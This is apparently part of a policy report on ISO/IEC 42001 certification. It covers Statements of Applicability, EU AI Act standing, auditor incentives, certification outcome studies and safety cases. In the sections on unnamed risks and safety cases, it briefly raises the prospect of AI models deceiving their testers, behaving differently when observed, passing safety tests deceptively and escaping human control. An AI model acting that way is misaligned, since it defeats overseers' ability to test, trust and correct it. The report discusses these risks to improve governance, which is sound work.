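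ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, except in rare cases where the certified organisation has requested secrecy, for instance on security grounds. The body does not have to disclose the SoA, and must treat it as confidential unless the organisation makes it public. The organisation itself is required to share its necessary controls only "as appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion.

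Public access therefore varies by company. SAP describes its AI SoA on a public page, while Automation Anywhere's certificate gives only the SoA's version and date. A customer usually has to ask the company for the document and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Job applicants and members of the public, whom the controls are often supposed to protect, have much less bargaining power.

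### Standing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes detailed requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The retailer's CV model would be one of these, because Annex III of the Act lists software that filters job applications. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show that the model complies with the Act. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

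The Act also gives companies less freedom than the standard does. It requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems however the retailer scores the risk. Once those duties apply, the retailer will have no sound reason to exclude event logs (A.6.2.8) for its CV model, and its SoA should cite the law as well as the risk.

If a high-risk AI system conforms to a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its request for these standards, the European Commission attached this presumption of conformity to AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations and gives no such presumption.

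The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026 did not change this. The European edition carries the prefix "EN", as harmonised standards under the Act do, so buyers could easily mistake it for one. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the text is technically unchanged from the 2023 version. The EVS (2026) catalogue entry for the Estonian edition lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

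EN 18286, the standard written for the Act, covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives its application date as 14 October 2026.

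EN 18286 has a formal role under the Act that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, but it covers only the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. The Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A provider that follows EN 18286 would still have to show that its system meets those articles. BSI describes EN 18286 as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company should be able to reuse some of its procedures and records.

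The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the retailer's CV model, and from August 2028 for other high-risk systems. However, the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, which covers the retailer's chatbot, took effect on 2 August 2026.

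## Whether a justified list of controls reduces AI risk

An SoA could reduce AI risk in two ways. Writing it may lead an organisation to notice controls it lacks, and the audit may lead the organisation to make its controls work. CEPA, a policy institute, writes in a commentary on certified AI companies that the certificate confirms a company has a process for managing AI risks, but does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Few people would dispute this, but they disagree about whether the process makes such failures less likely.

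### The organisation judges its own risks

An organisation sets its own scope and risk threshold, and may exclude a control because its own assessment found no need for it. An organisation that wants a short list of controls can therefore produce one and still give a reason for every exclusion.

The fictional retailer, for example, could have avoided adding controls for the career-break risk in its CV model by setting its threshold at 20 instead of 10. The SoA would have been shorter and its exclusions would still have followed from the risk assessment, but applicants with career breaks would have had no protection.

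The best reply is that outsiders check this work. The organisation must compare its controls with Annex A and give a written reason for each omission. An auditor can then easily spot a weak reason, such as the retailer's claim that it needed no complaints channel because nobody had complained.

These checks should catch careless exclusions. They are less effective against a high threshold, because the standard sets no limit for an auditor to cite. A narrow scope can also be hard to challenge. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) describes a fictional company, Meridian Robotics, whose scope omits the network that carries commands and stop messages to its robots. An auditor should object to that omission, since the network is plainly part of how the robots work. It would be harder to object if Meridian had left out a whole AI system unrelated to the robots.

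### Controls that exist mainly on paper

Many Annex A controls only require an organisation to define or document something, so a well-written document can meet them whatever the AI system does. An organisation could therefore implement every control in its SoA while the system continues to harm people.

Kavanagh (2026), in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line*, points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a machine-learning system for detecting fraud severely harmed thousands of families. Amnesty International called the system's human oversight "formal but not effective". The scandal predates ISO/IEC 42001, so it illustrates how a documented control can be ineffective but doesn't test the standard itself.

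In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. Organisations respond, he argued, by producing things that are easy to audit, such as policies and records. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures people whether or not the work has improved. An SoA is open to this criticism because it is a list of controls written partly for an auditor to read, though Power's theory cannot show that any particular audit has become such a ritual.

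Clause 8.1 partly addresses the criticism by requiring the organisation to monitor whether its controls work. But the organisation still decides what counts as working. If the retailer's test allowed the model to reject applicants with career breaks twice as often as others, the model could do so and still pass every time.

Surve and colleagues tried to measure this gap. They separate conformity, meaning that an organisation meets a requirement, from assurance, which depends on how well the evidence shows that the organisation monitors and improves the underlying practice. They broke clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions and wrote a set of records for Meridian, including an SoA. An assessor judged whether the records met each requirement and scored the practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. The assurance rating was the average of three of these (monitoring, improvement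 and coordination across the parts of the robot system), and an average of at least 2.5 counted as high.

Meridian met 143 of the 159 requirements (89.9%), but only 49 of those 143 (34.3%) had high assurance. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under four other methods of calculation. Meridian's SoA recorded some controls as implemented although no operational evidence supported this, and nobody monitored how well its AI models performed in use.

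The researchers invented both the company and the scoring rules, so these figures do not show how common the problem is among real organisations. Meridian also could not have obtained a certificate in that state, because it had seven major nonconformities. The 94 requirements that it met without high assurance matter more, because an audit would not have forced Meridian to do anything more about them.

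The researchers also applied their method to a real accident. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene in time, and investigators later criticised how Cruise had reported the incident.

The public record was detailed enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. Accident reports describe failures and rarely mention routine work that went well, so the high share of nonconformities is unsurprising. The accident also happened two months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, so it cannot show whether certification would have helped.

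The case shows that engineers may learn little from an audit finding. Cruise's poor communication and the robotaxi's decision to pull over both counted as major nonconformities. Clearer disclosure rules could have improved the communication, but the decision to pull over called for changes to the software that controls the car after a collision. Surve and colleagues therefore label each finding with the part of the system it concerns. They do not claim that this would have prevented the accident.

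### Risks that the list does not name

If Annexes A and C omit a serious risk, organisations that work from them will probably overlook it. Their SoAs could then give a good reason for including or excluding each control and still not address that risk.

Many AI safety researchers worry that a model might deceive the people who test it, or that people might lose the ability to stop or correct it. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical edition of the standard, has no heading that names either risk, even in Annex B, where the headings correspond to the controls in Annex A. Annex C has headings for 11 objectives, including fairness, privacy and safety, and for seven sources of risk, including hardware problems, lack of transparency and the level of automation. Loss of control could come under the level of automation, and deception perhaps under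 lack of transparency, but the reader would have to think of them first.

This gap may be growing. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 is falling further behind general-purpose AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It says the EU AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, have the same problem.

Defenders can answer that clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to add any controls it needs beyond those in Annex A. A developer worried about deception could, for example, add as a control a test that compares how a model behaves when it seems to be under observation and when it does not. Once that control was in the SoA, auditors would ask for the test results.

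The defenders are right about what the standard requires, but a company can only add a control for a risk it has already recognised. Auditors may not notice a missing control either, if their training centres on the same 38 controls. This hardly matters for the retailer, since a model that only screens CVs has little opportunity to escape human control. It matters much more for the companies that build the most capable models, because the annexes omit some of their most serious risks and the companies must identify these themselves.

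### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Companies choose and pay their certification body, and they can switch to another. A body with a reputation for refusing certificates would probably lose clients, so certification bodies have a financial reason to be lenient, even if no individual auditor intends to be.

A randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that such incentives matter. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state regulator. They randomly assigned half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system.

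In the new system, the plants could not choose their auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning. The auditors knew that the chance of a repeat visit was 20%, and in the second year their pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

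Accreditation and the rules on auditors' independence are safeguards against this conflict of interest in ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but they are quite new for AI. According to CEPA, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in January 2026.

Gujarat also had safeguards that required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed auditors to lose their licence for inaccurate reports. The false reports continued despite these safeguards because the plants still chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Under ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation, the client also chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors know when an accreditation body is watching them, whereas the repeat visits in Gujarat came as a surprise.

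The trial does not show that AI auditors are lenient, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Audit fees in Gujarat were often too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than checking an auditor's judgement that a company has chosen suitable controls.

The same method would still suit some parts of an AI audit. An accreditation body could send a second auditor to the retailer unannounced to ask for the same career-break tests, then compare the two auditors' findings. It is less clear which of the Gujarat changes an AI scheme would need most, because the researchers introduced them together. They found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself.

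### Accidents and data breaches after certification

Accident records are a more direct way to find out whether certification changes what organisations achieve. OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety that BSI published in 1999, later became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 sets requirements for an organisation's processes, not its results. Studies in three countries reached different conclusions about its effect.

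The most favourable result comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. Workplaces that sought certification also tended to be safer already.

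*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that became certified with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The certified group's risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to seek a certificate. Workplaces may also have improved while preparing for the audit, in which case the standard had some benefit before certification.

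*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. The certified firms reported 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 in the other firms, a difference that could be due to chance. The certified firms also reported significantly more fatal accidents. Firms in dangerous industries were more likely to be certified, so this does not show that certification made work more dangerous. A survey taken at one time cannot separate the effect of certification from the effect of the industry.

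The studies suggest that certified workplaces are often somewhat safer, but they don't establish how much of the difference comes from certification. A certificate can still help a customer choose a supplier, because careful firms tend to get certified. A government would gain nothing from that tendency if it made certification compulsory, since careless firms would then get certificates too.

Evidence on information security is thinner. Limited data make the return on security spending hard to measure, according to *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), and only a small minority of firms try to calculate it. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that share prices reacted positively, on average, to 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. It did not measure breaches, and share prices reflect what investors expect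 from a certificate, which may have little to do with whether it prevents attacks.

South Korea's ISMS-P certificate covers security and personal data and follows the model of ISO/IEC 27001, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported in December 2025 that 27 of the 263 certified companies had suffered data breaches and that none had lost its certificate. That rate, about one in ten, is hard to interpret without a figure for similar uncertified companies. The government nevertheless announced a reform in April 2026 to close the gap between paper compliance and actual security. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* describes a move from assessing documents to continuous on-site inspection, under which companies that do not fix their deficiencies would lose their certificates.

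A scheme that prescribes technical controls might reduce risk more than one that lets companies choose them. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme prescribes its controls, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre reports that certificate holders are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the insurance that accompanies the certificate. Careful firms are probably more likely to join the scheme, so the controls may account for only part of the difference.

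There seems to be no comparable study of outcomes for ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects. Few companies have yet held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for three years, the period for which Dyreborg and colleagues followed workplaces after certification.

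The safety results may also overstate what to expect from AI certification. An injury at work is hard to miss, and the employer bears part of the cost. An applicant whom the retailer's model rejects unfairly may never find out, and the retailer loses very little, so it has less reason to make its controls work than a factory has to prevent accidents. Researchers would also struggle to count the harm, because unfair rejections by AI are not officially recorded as injuries are.

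### A safety case for one AI system

Some critics would rather ask an organisation for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Offshore operators and companies in other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have studied how to apply them to advanced AI. Kavanagh, who led AI governance work at Microsoft and AWS and now sells courses on it, considers governance incomplete without such an argument. He thinks certification indicates "almost nothing" about whether a specific system is currently behaving safely.

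The retailer could write both documents, and they would differ as follows.

| | The retailer's SoA | A safety case for its CV model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All the AI systems in scope | One version of the model, used to fill jobs in shops |
| Main claim | The retailer has identified the controls it needs | The model does not unfairly disadvantage suitable applicants |
| Support | A reason for each inclusion and exclusion | Test results, checks on recruiters' decisions, and an argument for relying on them |
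| What would refute it | A necessary control is missing, or a stated reason is false | Applicants with career breaks still lose out, even with every control in place |

A reviewer of the safety case would ask questions that the SoA leaves open. Do the CVs in the test resemble those that applicants now send? If the retailer secretly added some strong CVs to the proposed rejections, how many would the recruiters decide not to reject? How large a difference in rejection rates is acceptable, and why? An unconvincing answer to any of them would weaken the main claim, even if the retailer had run every test on time.

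A safety case also has weaknesses. The company usually writes its own and can choose favourable evidence. Safety cases are expensive, so a firm with 200 minor AI tools could not sensibly write one for each, and a new version of a model may require a new argument. A safety case for the most capable models may be impossible to complete. For example, a developer trying to show that its model does not deceive people would rely heavily on tests, which a deceptive model might pass.

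The two documents can work together. Surve and colleagues point out that industrial control systems already have separate standards for managing security (ISO/IEC 27001) and for technical system design (IEC 62443). Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer could add a control to its SoA that forbids releasing any hiring model without a safety case and an independent review. Auditors would then check that the safety case existed and that someone qualified had reviewed it before the release, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether the argument was sound.
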